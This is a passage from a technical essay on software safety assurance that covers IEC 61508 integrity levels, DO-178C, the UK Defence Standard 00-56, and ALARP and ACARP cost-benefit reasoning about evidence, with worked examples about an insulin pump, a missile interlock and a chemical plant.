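Weaver and colleagues criticized standards under which developers show that software is fit for use mainly by following a prescribed process. They wanted evidence about the software itself to come before evidence about how it was developed.

They call evidence that the software meets a safety requirement "direct". An analysis of the longest time that the dose routine could take to run would be direct evidence that it responds in time. "Backing" evidence shows that the direct evidence is sound, for example that the analysts were competent and examined the version that the factory installs. Weaver and colleagues normally want both for every claim at the bottom of a safety argument. (They also use "reinforcement", but for something different from the factor in the table: evidence, such as the service record of current systems, that lets engineers stretch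 direct evidence to meet a more demanding requirement.)

Backing evidence is useful only if there is direct evidence to back. If a company has excellent training and careful version control but never analysed the dose routine, it has shown nothing about how long the routine takes. A long section on training can hide this gap in a single argument that combines safety and confidence, but not in a separate confidence argument, where the training records have to support a particular report.

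Process evidence supports trustworthiness much better than it supports appropriateness. Better training would not have helped the testers who weighed a day's worth of insulin, because their procedure couldn't reveal a sudden burst.

### What is left to those who want numbers

Hawkins and colleagues accept that confidence is a quantity, the probability that a claim is true, but they use only verbal arguments. They hold that engineers can't calculate confidence until they have worked out where the doubts come from, except where the evidence is purely statistical, as with the 300 pumps. They leave the calculation to "those who believe that quantification can reap further utility". Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) are among those who have attempted it, in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*.

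In the example of the ten modes, an engineer who starts with numbers might score coverage at 0.7 and trustworthiness at 0.9, multiply them and report a confidence of 0.63. This isn't the probability that the claim is true, which could be far higher if the three untested modes run exactly the same code as the other seven, or close to zero if an untested mode is known to have failed on an earlier model.

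## How much evidence a given risk demands

On the insulin pump, the routine that draws graphs needed only ordinary testing, while the routine that calculates doses needed more. Someone had to set these requirements before anyone could judge whether either routine met them. Engineers mainly do this either by following a standard that assigns the risk a level and prescribes work for that level, or by choosing evidence to suit the system and arguing that it is enough for the risk. The British Ministry of Defence moved from the first approach to the second in 2004.

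### From a risk to an integrity level

IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics and software, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). Engineers identify a hazard, estimate how likely and how severe its consequences are, and work out how much a safety function must reduce the risk. This sets a limit on failures, which determines the level. The limit is an hourly failure rate for a function that works continuously, and a probability of failure each time it is needed for one that acts only on demand, such as an emergency shutdown.

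| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Probability of failure on demand | Failure-free testing needed to show the upper hourly limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 34,000 years |

The last column is not part of the standard. If software fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance that it runs for *t* hours without failing is e^(−λ*t*), which falls to 5% when λ*t* is about 3. Engineers who want 95% confidence that the rate is below λ therefore need about 3/λ hours of testing without a failure.

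Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010), in *Software safety*, report that statistical testing before release can generally demonstrate failure rates of 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴ per hour. By the same formula, that takes between four months and three and a half years of testing. The target for the most critical airliner software is 10⁻⁹ per hour, and they cite an estimate by Butler and Finelli that testing for this rate would take 114,155 years, or a billion hours, which is just long enough to expect one failure.

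Hardware failure rates are easier to estimate because hardware fails through wear and corrosion, and industry databases record how often. Software fails because of mistakes in its specification or design, and new software has no failure record, so standards prescribe the work developers must do instead of requiring a measured failure rate.

DO-178C, the guidelines for airliner software, has levels from A to E, depending on what a failure could do to the aircraft. The level determines how many objectives the developers must meet and how many of these need an independent check. Thrust reversers, for example, slow an aircraft after landing. Suppose one line of code opens them if the pilot has pulled a lever and the wheels are on the ground. At level C, one test that runs the line is enough. At level B, the developers also need a test in which the reversers stay shut. At level A, they must show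 that each condition can change the outcome by itself, which takes three tests.

### The step from a level to a failure rate

Suppose a company has done everything that IEC 61508 prescribes for SIL 3. To conclude that its software meets the SIL 3 failure rate, someone has to reason as follows:

1. The developers carried out the activities prescribed for SIL 3.
2. Developers who carry out these activities produce software that fails less than once in ten million hours.
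3. Therefore this software fails less than once in ten million hours.

An auditor can check the first statement, but the second is hard to establish. Habli and colleagues quote DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, according to which developing software to a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software". They also cite Felix Redmill, who observed that people chose the activities for each SIL by value judgement, and that even following them carefully does not necessarily achieve the level. John McDermid went further and argued that the evidence did not support the assumption that processes for higher levels produce software with lower failure rates, though he did not regard his assessment as conclusive.

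Better evidence is difficult to get. Weaver and colleagues point out that investigators struggle to detect software failures in accidents, that companies treat failure data as commercially sensitive, and that the required failure rates are extremely low. The good safety record of airliners gives some support to the second statement, but it covers the industry's practice as a whole, so it doesn't show whether the extra work at level A made that software more reliable than it would have been at level B.

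Habli and colleagues call the distance between a good process and a low failure rate a "large inductive gap", which they explain by separating integrity from assurance. Integrity is how rarely a function fails, which is a matter of chance (aleatoric uncertainty). Assurance is the confidence engineers can justify in a claim, which is limited by what they know (epistemic uncertainty). Fitting a second, independent cut-off to the pump improves its integrity, while testing the first cut-off for another month improves only assurance, unless the tests find something to fix. If a company is asked how rarely a function fails and replies "we followed the SIL 3 process", it has described its assurance instead.

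They propose to narrow the gap with an argument about the software itself. Engineers first make claims about features that directly reduce the failure rate, such as redundancy or the handling of unexpected errors. When they run out of such features, they turn to tests and analyses, which only show how well they know the software. The assurance then has to be "commensurate with" the integrity requirement. Process records support the trustworthiness of particular test results instead of substituting for a failure rate.

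This makes the reasoning easier to check, because a reader can see which evidence is relevant to which failure. But it doesn't show how to convert a failure rate into an amount of assurance. Habli and colleagues accept that judgements of assurance will always be subjective, and say that the argument's writer and reader have to agree on them.

Hawkins and Kelly argue in *A Structured Approach to Selecting and Justifying Software Safety Evidence* that IEC 61508 lists detailed evidence for each level but gives too little rationale for an engineer to judge whether the items are sufficient for a particular system. They would instead start from a claim and ask whether this type of evidence could support it, whether this particular item does, and whether the item is trustworthy. For example, a code review could not support the claim that the software always responds in time, because reviewers can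 look for mistakes but cannot directly demonstrate the behaviour.

### How Defence Standard 00-56 changed

The Ministry of Defence published the first, interim issue of Defence Standard 00-56 in April 1991 and Issue 2 in December 1996. *Safety Management*, a paper on the interim standard, describes a requirement to record in a hazard log how critical each item was and what safety work people had done on it. The log was central to the evidence for an assessor.

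The main change came with Issue 3 in December 2004. Hamilton, in *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards*, describes it as a move away from mandating specific processes. Suppliers now had to justify their systems with safety cases. This gave them more flexibility, especially with off-the-shelf products, because a supplier can look for new evidence about a finished product but cannot change how it was developed. Issue 4, dated June 2007, kept this approach. According to its revision note, the Ministry of Defence updated the text for clarity and removed the "interim" label.

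Issue 4 requires the "quantity and quality" of evidence to be commensurate with the system's potential risk, its complexity and "the unfamiliarity of the circumstances involved". The equivalent scope clause in Issue 3, the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems Part 1 Requirements* (2004), listed only risk and complexity. According to an extract from the ministry's guidance in GlobalSpec's catalogue of standards, a new solution to a familiar problem, such as automating a manual task, needs a justification of why it is acceptable in its setting. If the problem is also new, the guidance calls for much more detailed analysis and a greater depth of evidence.

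"Potential risk" means the risk the system would pose without safeguards. A missile with excellent interlocks therefore needs evidence suited to the risk it would pose without them. This is sensible because the evidence has to show that the interlocks work, and a supplier who assumed they did could justify collecting less. The evidence for an individual safeguard must be in proportion to how much that safeguard reduces the risk.

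The mandatory part of Issue 4 requires suppliers to provide objective evidence "where possible" and requires the evidence to be diverse. It does not define "objective" or rank tests above analyses or expert opinion.

Under Issue 4, a contractor had to respond to counter-evidence from service but had a weaker duty to look for it beforehand. The mandatory part does not use the term "counter-evidence", but it requires the contractor to find out "the true situation" if data from service might refute the safety case, and to take action to make the system safe if the data do refute it. The instruction to challenge the evidence and arguments throughout the life of the safety case "in an attempt to refute them" uses "should" rather than "shall".

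Issue 4 also kept integrity levels as an option. Its guidance, quoted by Menon and colleagues, gives a safety integrity requirement as one way to make rigour vary with risk. The supplier still had to show that the resulting evidence was sufficient.

### What the Standard of Best Practice told contractors

Project teams found it hard to apply a standard that set goals but didn't specify how much evidence was needed to meet them. Menon and colleagues mention the Chinook Mark 3 helicopter, whose project team struggled to determine whether the engine control and cockpit display software was safe. The interim Standard of Best Practice, completed in August 2009, offered such teams guidance.

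Contractors had to argue that their software's safety requirements were right for the system's hazards, that the software met those requirements, and that engineers could trace each one from a hazard down to the code. They also had to argue that the software and its development process were good enough for a reader to trust the evidence. Contractors had to identify every assurance deficit they could and justify each one.

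Managers then reviewed the argument repeatedly during development, with advice from safety experts, and chose one of four outcomes:

- If every deficit had a justification, development continued.
- If a deficit lacked one but someone had identified a way to provide it, development continued with that work added to the plan.
- If the deficit required changes to earlier work, the team repeated those steps.
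- If nobody had a strategy for reducing the deficit enough, the project entered a "containment" phase.

In containment, the team looked for other remedies, such as a safeguard in another part of the system, which needed the cooperation of that part's developers. If nothing worked, the next step was to consider changing the circumstances in which people would use the software. A project could reach final acceptance only with an acceptable safety argument.

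Contractors did not have to remove every deficit. They could justify leaving some in place on grounds of cost, an approach called ACARP ("as confident as reasonably practicable"). Menon and colleagues stress that the same kind of deficit might be negligible in one system and intolerable in another, so no standard form of argument would be sufficient for every system. This approach contrasts with a fixed list for each level, and it means that two competent people could reach different answers about the same software.

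### Why suppliers and integrators disagreed

A large military platform, such as a ship, contains software from many companies. An integrator combines their products and makes the safety case for the whole. Hawkins and Kelly (2012) report in *A Framework for Determining the Sufficiency of Software Safety Assurance* that integrators on such projects often had to do a lot of expensive extra work after suppliers delivered their software and evidence.

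Suppliers differed about what counted as an acceptable approach to software safety. Some provided too little evidence, and some claimed to have developed "safe software" without demonstrating it. Suppliers also didn't understand how their software could contribute to platform hazards, though this was not necessarily their fault. A company that makes a display can't know that a frozen reading would be dangerous unless someone tells it what the crew use the reading for.

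Hawkins and Kelly therefore want integrators to tell each supplier early on which hazards its software could contribute to and how critical each contribution is. The supplier writes a risk argument and a confidence argument. The risk argument addresses the same five principles whatever the criticality, but the required confidence depends on which of four criticality levels applies. For "High" criticality, the supplier must have taken all reasonably practicable steps to show that the software will always meet its safety requirements. For "Low", some uncertainty that could lead to a violation may remain, but no violation should be expected in normal operation.

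These levels resemble integrity levels, but they set a standard for confidence in a claim and let the supplier choose the activities. A supplier may reuse evidence it produced for DO-178B or IEC 61508 if it fills any gaps. Evans and Kelly (2008), in *Defence Standard 00-56 Issue 4 and Civil Standards*, had already compared such standards with the principles of 00-56, including the principle that evidence should match risk and complexity.

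The definition of the top level, "Critical", is a mistake because it requires "absolute assurance" and "no uncertainty". No supplier can provide these, because some assurance deficits always remain. A supplier who took the definition literally could never finish, and one who claimed to have met it would have to hide whatever remained unknown. The lower definitions are more usable. A supplier and an integrator could still disagree about whether a violation is "unlikely", but they would at least know the wording before the work began.

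### The standard in 2026

Issue 4 of the Ministry of Defence standard is no longer current. A catalogue entry indicates that a later issue replaced it in January 2014. Issue 8, dated 14 October 2023, appears to be in force in 2026. The standard's number is now written 00-056.

In Issue 8 of 00-056, the Ministry of Defence changed every "should" requirement to "shall" to avoid commercial ambiguity, though contractors can still negotiate which clauses apply. The standard still prescribes few methods, and the ministry encourages contractors to use civil standards where possible. A contractor who does so must identify where the chosen standard differs from 00-056 and document how to resolve the differences. The ministry's accompanying guidance has annexes on adopting IEC 61508 and an American military standard.

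Issue 8 "does not impose an integrity scheme", but the contractor has to set either a probability of failure or a requirement for "design integrity", meaning the rigour of the development process, for each safety function. In the notes, design integrity stands "in place of an absolute probability of failure". Habli and colleagues warned about this substitution, so contractors still need an argument to connect the process with the product's behaviour.

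Much of that argument now falls under a companion standard, 00-055, which covers "programmable elements" such as software. In the 1990s, an earlier version required formal (mathematical) methods for the most critical software. In *Defence Standards 00-56, 00-55 and 00-27* (2015), DE&S, the ministry's procurement organisation, announced a very different version with five objectives. Under four of them, engineers must define safety requirements that address the software's contribution to hazards, preserve those requirements as the design becomes more detailed, show that the software meets them, and deal with failures that emerge along the way. The fifth requires confidence in the other four to be commensurate with the software's contribution to risk. Contractors can use civil standards to meet these objectives if they can show that the standards are adequate.

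### A missile interlock under both systems

Habli and colleagues use the example of a long-range air-to-air missile. A fault in its interlock handler software could contribute to a premature launch, and the integrity requirement is 2 × 10⁻⁸. If this is a rate per hour, the function belongs in SIL 3. Suppose nobody knows what the interlock does if the aircraft's power dips briefly and the software restarts.

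A company that follows IEC 61508 would carry out the activities for SIL 3, such as testing the interlock, reviewing its code and perhaps analysing a model of the interlock's states. An assessor would check the records and find them complete. But if every test began with the interlock already running on steady power, none of the results would cover a restart. The checklist shows which activities the team carried out, but has no obvious place to record what those activities left unknown. The assumption that SIL 3 work produces software that meets the target would not appear as a deficit either, because the company took it from the standard.

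Issue 4 of 00-56 would require the supplier to write an argument. Habli and colleagues' version relies on two interlock handlers of different design, so that a fault in one need not cause a launch. They warn that it is hard to say exactly how reliable each handler must then be, and a rough calculation shows why. If the two failed independently, each could fail with a probability of 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ in any hour and the pair would still meet the target, because the chance of both failing in the same hour would be (1.4 × 10⁻⁴)² ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁸. Testing one handler on ten rigs for about three months could demonstrate that rate. But if one failure in a thousand had a cause that affected both handlers, joint failures would occur at about 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, seven times the target.

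The argument therefore depends on a claim that the handlers won't fail together. A reviewer who reads that claim has a reason to ask what the handlers share, and may think of the power supply. This is an advantage over the checklist, but Issue 4 does not require the supplier to list what remains unknown. A supplier who overlooked power dips, or chose not to mention them, could still submit a persuasive argument based on the handlers' different designs.

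The supplier and integrator may also not record how much evidence they require. The supplier might consider three months of testing commensurate with the risk, while the integrator expects a mathematical analysis as well. Both could sign a contract that calls for "commensurate" evidence without noticing that they disagree. Under the shortfall definition, the integrator would see an assurance deficit and the supplier would not.

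The Standard of Best Practice would require the supplier to record and justify the restart problem, but only if someone had found it. Menon and colleagues warn that software developers may get too little information from the people responsible for the wider system. The aircraft's engineers may know that its power dips whenever the pilot switches generators, and the supplier's testers may know that they always tested with steady power. Unless one group asks the other, the problem will not appear in either company's documents.

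## When remaining uncertainty may be accepted

Suppose the missile's supplier discovers that nobody knows how the interlock behaves after a power dip. It could run more tests, commission a mathematical analysis, or leave the question open and explain why. In 2009, Menon, Hawkins and McDermid proposed making this choice much as British employers already decide how much to spend on reducing a risk.

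### How much an employer must spend on a risk

British law requires employers to reduce many risks as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The phrase gets its meaning mainly from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. The Court of Appeal weighed the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and held that an owner could leave out a measure only by showing that these were in "gross disproportion" to the risk. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, takes this to favour safety, so an employer may have to pay for a measure that costs somewhat more than its benefits are worth.

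The cost can include production lost while workers install the measure, but the employer's ability to pay is irrelevant. If several options pass the test, the employer must choose the one that leaves the least risk, even if another is much cheaper.

Most of these decisions involve no arithmetic, because employers can follow established good practice. Under HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist*, an employer can't use a calculation to avoid good practice unless its alternative is clearly at least as effective. Where no good practice exists, the employer can divide the cost of a measure by its benefit and compare the result with a "disproportion factor". There is no formula for this factor, but HSE cites rules of thumb based on its submission to a 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones.

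HSE gives the example of a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340. The chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years. Using values from 2003, HSE puts the benefit of eliminating the risk at £9,283. With a factor of 10, the company might have to spend up to about £93,000.

### From risk to confidence

ACARP ("as confident as reasonably practicable") applies the same reasoning to evidence. Menon and colleagues describe resolving an assurance deficit as "buying" information, which may or may not be worth the price. Under the scheme, which Hawkins and Kelly also set out in 2009, engineers judge the deficit's impact with the two-stage test and then put the deficit into one of three categories:

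- An *intolerable* deficit has too much impact on the claimed level of risk for anyone to justify it under any circumstances.
- A *broadly acceptable* deficit has a negligible impact, so engineers need not spend any more on it.
- A *tolerable* deficit falls in between. Engineers may leave it in place only if the cost of addressing it is out of proportion to the impact of leaving it.

Menon and colleagues think that a formal cost-benefit analysis is possible in theory, but that a verbal comparison will often be more useful.

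Hawkins and colleagues wrote in 2011 that the effort spent on a deficit should reflect its risk. Experts judge this risk by how likely the affected assertion is to be false and how badly that would damage the safety argument.

Both papers refer to ALARP, but neither includes the word "gross" in its own rule. Read literally, these rules would let a company stop gathering evidence as soon as the next piece cost more than it was worth. This duty is weaker than the one in *Edwards* and can lead to a different decision.

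### An invented example

All the figures for the plant in this example are invented. Suppose a chemical plant relies on software to shut down a reactor that overheats, and the safety argument asserts that the software always responds in time. Engineers think there is a 2% chance that this is false. If it is, late shutdowns will cause an average of 0.01 deaths a year over the plant's remaining 20 years. The expected number of deaths due to the doubt is

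0.02 × 0.01 × 20 = 0.004.

If preventing a death is valued at £2 million, removing the doubt is worth £8,000. With a disproportion factor of 10, the company must be prepared to spend up to £80,000 on removing it. It therefore has to pay for a £50,000 test campaign, but not for a £400,000 mathematical proof that the software always responds in time.

HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, updated in November 2026, gives a slightly higher value for preventing a fatal injury, £2,264,000 in 2025 prices, which raises the limit to about £90,600. HSE also allows companies to discount future safety benefits. At its rate of 1.5% a year, the limit falls to about £78,000, close to the original figure.

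The 2% matters much more. If the engineers can say only that the chance is between 0.2% and 20%, the decision could go either way for both kinds of evidence.

| Chance that the assertion is false | Spending limit | £50,000 test campaign | £400,000 proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | £8,000 | Company may omit it | Company may omit it |
| 2% | £80,000 | Company must do it | Company may omit it |
| 20% | £800,000 | Company must do it | Company must do it |

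The tests become compulsory when the chance reaches 1.25%, and the proof when it reaches 10%. It is hard to see how an engineer could show that the chance was 2% rather than 1%.

HSE errs on the side of safety when faced with such uncertainty. It warns in its checklist that inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more. If a company has not used the most cautious value, and the cost exceeds the limit by a smaller factor than the uncertainty, the calculation is not a compelling reason to reject a measure. The proof costs five times the limit, but the chance that the assertion is false could be ten times the engineers' estimate, so by HSE's standard the company can't reject the proof on this calculation alone. It would need to show that 20% is too pessimistic, which might cost much less than the proof. For the same reason, it can't use the 0.2% figure to avoid the tests.

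The choice of factor also needs to be justified, because 10 is at the top of HSE's range. If only the plant's workers were at risk, a factor of 3 would give a limit of £24,000 and the company could omit the tests. Without any factor, as in the literal reading of ACARP, the limit would be £8,000.

### Whether engineers can measure confidence

To weigh confidence against cost, engineers must be able to say which of two arguments deserves more confidence, and roughly how much more. In *Uncertainty and Confidence in Safety Logic*, Graydon compares five ways of expressing confidence and finds that none is ideal for every use.

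Some of these ways only rank claims. A company could raise a claim from assurance level 2 to level 3 for £50,000, but the levels don't show whether the improvement is worth the money. Another is to count the doubts that engineers have eliminated, as in "3 of 4 defeaters eliminated". This may not even rank claims correctly, because the fourth doubt could matter more than the other three together, and the count omits any doubts that nobody has thought of.

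Probabilities are easier to compare with costs. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) treats confidence as a subjective probability, so an engineer who is 95% confident has 5% doubt. But experts disagree about the numbers. Graydon describes an exercise in which twelve experts estimated how likely a system was to fail, then revised their estimates after considering one another's reasons. Three doubters still gave the system a very high failure rate, and the averages of the other nine appeared to spread over two or three orders of magnitude. The example's range of 0.2% to 20% spans two orders of magnitude, so it is not unusually wide.

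Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) observe in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* that many methods for assessing confidence exist, but little is known about their use in practice.

Engineers can probably still sort deficits into three broad categories, because that requires only a rough ordering. This supports Menon and colleagues' preference for verbal comparisons. A spending limit in pounds is more useful for identifying which estimate the decision depends on than for making the decision.

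### Whether engineers can foresee what evidence will be worth

Unlike a machine guard, which improves safety as soon as someone fits it, a test helps only if it reveals a fault that someone then fixes. The £80,000 limit therefore holds only if the tests would certainly reveal the problem if there were one. If they had only a 60% chance of revealing it, they would be worth £4,800 and the limit would fall to £48,000, so the company would no longer have to run the £50,000 campaign. The cost of fixing any faults found would also count against the tests.

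Before running a test, engineers need to know how often tests of its kind reveal the type of fault in question. A company could learn this from its records of faults that earlier tests caught and missed. But evidence about the value of assurance work is scarce, and Habli, Alexander and Hawkins report many anecdotes of people questioning whether safety cases are worth their substantial cost.

ALARP has a similar problem. In a paper for the Hazards 29 conference on process safety, Miller argues that because major accidents are rare, there is very little legal precedent, and "unscientific methods" of prediction have developed almost unchallenged. If so, ACARP has the same weakness and a second one, because engineers have to predict both the accident and how much they would learn about it from a test.

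Each result also changes the next calculation. Suppose the tests would reveal 60% of such faults, and the software passes. The chance that the assertion is false falls from 2% to about 0.8%, and the limit on spending for further evidence falls to about £32,000. If the engineers had started at 20%, a pass would lower the chance to about 9% and the limit to about £364,000, so the company would no longer have to pay for the £400,000 proof.

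This is reasonable if the tests are as good as the engineers think, because the company has learned something. But a company that wanted to avoid the proof could run weak tests, exaggerate how many faults they would catch and use the pass to lower its limit. For physical safety measures, HSE normally compares every option with the present situation, so a company can't use a cheap measure to make a better one look unnecessary. That rule is harder to apply to evidence, because a good test result is a reason to change one's mind. A better precaution is to have someone independent estimate, before the tests are run, how many faults they would catch.

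### Deficits that no cost can excuse

Under HSE's checklist, a company can't use cost to justify an intolerable risk or "evidently poor engineering". The equivalent in ACARP is an intolerable assurance deficit, but Menon and colleagues give no figure or procedure for recognising one.

Some minimum level of confidence is necessary, because the rule about cost only determines when engineers may stop buying evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish how much confidence a decision requires from how much an argument provides. A company could find the next piece of evidence far too expensive and still have too little confidence to run the plant.

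Engineers could find the minimum acceptable confidence by comparing the risk added by the doubt with the risk they have claimed. Suppose the company claims in the plant's safety case that late shutdowns will cause at most 0.001 deaths a year. If there is a 2% chance that the assertion about response time is false, the doubt adds an average of 0.0002 deaths a year, so the claim needs only a small correction. A 20% chance adds 0.002, twice the total claimed, so the company can't keep its claim, however expensive it would be to prove the assertion.

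The company could make a weaker claim instead. Strigini (2025) notes that people who write out the probabilities behind an outlandish claim can sometimes prove a similar one, usually by making it more modest and finding some evidence. If the company admitted to a risk of 0.003 deaths a year, the regulator could decide whether that was tolerable. The floor for confidence would then follow from the floor for risk, so nobody would need to invent a separate one.

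This works only if engineers can put a limit on the harm that would follow if the assertion were false. If they have no idea how late the shutdown might be, even a 2% doubt could be intolerable. A simple relief valve that doesn't depend on the software could provide such a limit.

### Who may accept a deficit

Menon and colleagues leave the final decision to managers, who may belong to the contractor, the Ministry of Defence or both. The project must record who took part in the decision and, where appropriate, keep the documents that supported it. If the project relies on a safeguard elsewhere in the system, the decision also needs approval across the whole system.

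The UK Ministry of Defence's *System Safety Risk Management* (2019) requires project teams to work with the Duty Holder, the official responsible for the system's safety, to reduce remaining risks to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). It would make sense for the same official to see important assurance deficits too, because someone who accepts a risk of 0.001 deaths a year without knowing there is a 20% doubt about that estimate has not accepted the risk the system actually poses.

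The people who decide whether to accept remaining uncertainty may also have incentives to accept too much of it. Reinhardt (2013), in *Safety Assurance of Aviation Systems*, reviewed Australian military aircraft projects and found that the limitations of current assurance methods contributed to delays and to projects retaining risks. Shortfalls in evidence were a main source of difficulty. He also identified the incentives of people making decisions about risk and evidence as a major factor in whether safety standards work. For example, a manager with a fixed budget and a delivery date next month has a reason to conclude that another test campaign would be disproportionate. Recording the manager's name makes the decision easier to investigate afterwards, but it doesn't remove the incentive.

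### Standing in law and in standards

*Interpreting ALARP* (Menon, Bloomfield and Clement, 2013) describes ALARP as a legal requirement for all safety-related systems, but one that people often misinterpret. Its legal basis is also not fully settled. SHP's *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk* points out that *Edwards* was a personal-injury claim, not a criminal case, and predates the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974. HSE acknowledges that the courts have given little guidance on what ALARP means and no authoritative ruling on how large a disproportion must be to count as gross.

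ACARP has no comparable standing. It comes from interim guidance on an issue of Defence Standard 00-56 that the Ministry of Defence has since replaced. The ministry's current guidance on safety cases requires evidence that all identified risks are tolerable and ALARP. The University of York reports that its research on assurance has influenced national and international safety standards, but that influence doesn't make ACARP a duty.

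A company could still face legal trouble over a deficit. In a 1993 case involving the Science Museum, the Court of Appeal held that "risk" in part of the 1974 Act means the possibility of danger, not actual danger. If nobody knows whether the plant's software responds in time, there is arguably a possibility of danger even if the software turns out to be perfect. HSE also requires more rigorous arguments for ALARP where the initial risk is greater. A company that had skipped a cheap and obvious test would find it hard to make such an argument.

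### When good evidence is expensive

Critics can object that ACARP permits weak evidence wherever good evidence is expensive. Suppose two chemical plants have the same 2% doubt about their shutdown software, and a failure would kill the same number of people at each. The first company can settle the question with a £50,000 test campaign, so it must run the tests. The second has more complicated software, and only the £400,000 proof would settle the question, so it may leave the doubt in place. The second plant's neighbours get weaker evidence because their plant is harder to analyse. Complicated software is also more likely to contain mistakes, so ACARP would tend to permit weak evidence for the systems that most need strong evidence.

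The usual reply is that ACARP ties effort to risk. If a failure at the second plant would kill ten times as many people, the limit would rise to £800,000 and the company would have to pay for the proof. Spending £400,000 to avoid 0.004 expected deaths also amounts to £100 million per death avoided, and the company could probably save more people by spending the money on another hazard. Under ALARP, HSE likewise accepts that an old plant may remain more dangerous than a new one because fitting safety measures to an existing plant costs more.

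This reply is convincing if the 2% is a good estimate. But the less a company knows about its software, the less reason there is to trust its estimate of what further evidence would reveal. The second company uses the 2% to justify not gathering more evidence, but it based that estimate on the limited evidence it already had. ACARP is therefore least reliable for systems that are hard to analyse, and the developers of those systems have the most reason to invoke it.

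Expensive evidence is a good reason to reconsider the design. If a £60,000 relief valve would prevent the deaths whether or not the software responded in time, the company would have to fit it because its cost is within the £80,000 limit, even though the company could omit the proof.

A justification based on cost can also go out of date. HSE warns that new technology may make a higher standard reasonably practicable. If better tools reduced the price of the proof to £60,000, the second company could no longer call the cost disproportionate. The company should therefore record the quoted price and its date in the register of deficits, so that someone knows when to ask for a new quote.

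## Objections to a separate confidence argument

A confidence argument consists of inferences, context and evidence, just like the safety argument it supports. A sceptic can question any of these, so the confidence argument seems to need a confidence argument of its own. For example, an engineer who decides that a mathematical proof would cost too much has to defend the decision with estimates, price quotes and expert opinion, all of which can be doubted too.

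### Whether the justification ever ends

Suppose the safety argument cites a test report on the insulin pump's dose routine. In the confidence argument, the engineer claims that the testers were competent and cites their training records. The records could be wrong, so someone audits them, but the auditor could be careless.

Hawkins and colleagues let engineers end a confidence argument at a document that no reasonable observer would deny is positive evidence. This ends the regress too early. An engineer who applied the same low standard to the safety argument would stop at the test report and never start a confidence argument. Hawkins and colleagues also give no rule for when to stop supporting the claim that the remaining deficits are acceptable.

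A better reason to stop adding levels is that each further level usually matters less. A careless audit harms patients only if it missed false training records, those records concealed incompetent testers, and the testers missed a real fault. If each of these four failures has a 10% chance of happening given the ones before it, all four happen together once in 10,000 cases. An engineer can stop when the next level could not change the decision about the pump.

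Bloomfield and Rushby use a similar stopping condition, which they call indefeasibility. An argument is finished when its developers are confident that no remaining doubt could change the decision. This is more useful than the 2011 rule because it depends on what is at stake, but it still relies on judgement. The calculation above fails if one cause operates at several levels. If one dishonest manager hired the testers, signed their records and chose the auditor, that could account for everything except the fault. With a 10% chance of the fault and a 10% chance that the manager is dishonest, the result is one case in 100 instead of one in 10,000.

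The regress is a problem for every kind of argument, not just for separate confidence arguments. An engineer who puts a claim about the testers' competence in the main argument must also decide when to stop supporting that claim. A method built around objections must also allow for objections to those objections. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) describes how to represent several levels of them.

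### How large the second argument becomes

The 2011 pattern for an inference contains four claims. The pattern for evidence, which is also used for context, contains nine: one at the top, four about trustworthiness and four about appropriateness.

Consider a safety argument with 20 inferences, each of which leads to three lower claims. It has 61 claims including the one at the top, and 41 of them rest directly on evidence. If each of the 41 has one item of evidence and the argument also has four items of context, the full confidence argument needs

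20 × 4 + 45 × 9 = 485 claims.

That is eight times as many claims as the safety argument contains, before anyone lists a deficit. Each deficit can add three more claims, one that the deficit is acceptable and one for each of the two grounds. The patterns have 110 places for deficits, one for each inference and two for each item of context or evidence. One deficit in each place would bring the total to 815 claims.

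The pump example shows the same growth. The two levels of safety argument in the 2011 paper have 11 claims and ten assurance claim points (ACPs). The patterns would produce 75 confidence claims for these ACPs. Hawkins and colleagues work out only part of the confidence argument for one ACP.

Later work has produced even larger patterns. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) describe a method by Nair, Walkinshaw, Kelly and de la Vara in which engineers fill in a confidence pattern of at least 51 elements for every item of evidence. For 41 items, that would be at least 2,091 elements.

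In reply, the 2011 paper proposes selecting the assertions that matter most. An engineer who chose five inferences and ten items of evidence would need only 110 claims. Selecting assertions is probably the only way to make the method practical, but it can miss problems like the Bluetooth one.

Templates are another possible reply, because most of the 485 claims repeat the same few sentences. A claim that someone has identified the deficits would appear 110 times, and software could generate every copy in seconds. But reviewing the claims would still take as long, and a reviewer who has read the same sentence 80 times may not notice when the next copy is false. Engineers could instead list the assertions in a table, one per row, and write an argument only where a row needs more explanation.

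Sharing arguments reduces the work. If the 41 items of evidence came from six test rigs and analysis tools, engineers could write the four trustworthiness claims six times instead of 41, which would save 140 claims and leave 345. They couldn't share the claims about appropriateness, because those depend on what each item is supposed to show. Sharing also lets a reader see that 15 results depend on the same rig, but a mistake in the shared argument undermines all 15.

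Bloomfield and Rushby take reuse further with "assurance theories", which are general arguments about standard topics, such as how automated source code analysis can rule out certain errors. Ideally, experts would assess each theory in advance, and engineers would then only have to show that it applies to their system. Bloomfield and Rushby propose this for a single argument, but it would work just as well for a separate confidence argument.

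### Whether doubts belong beside the reasoning

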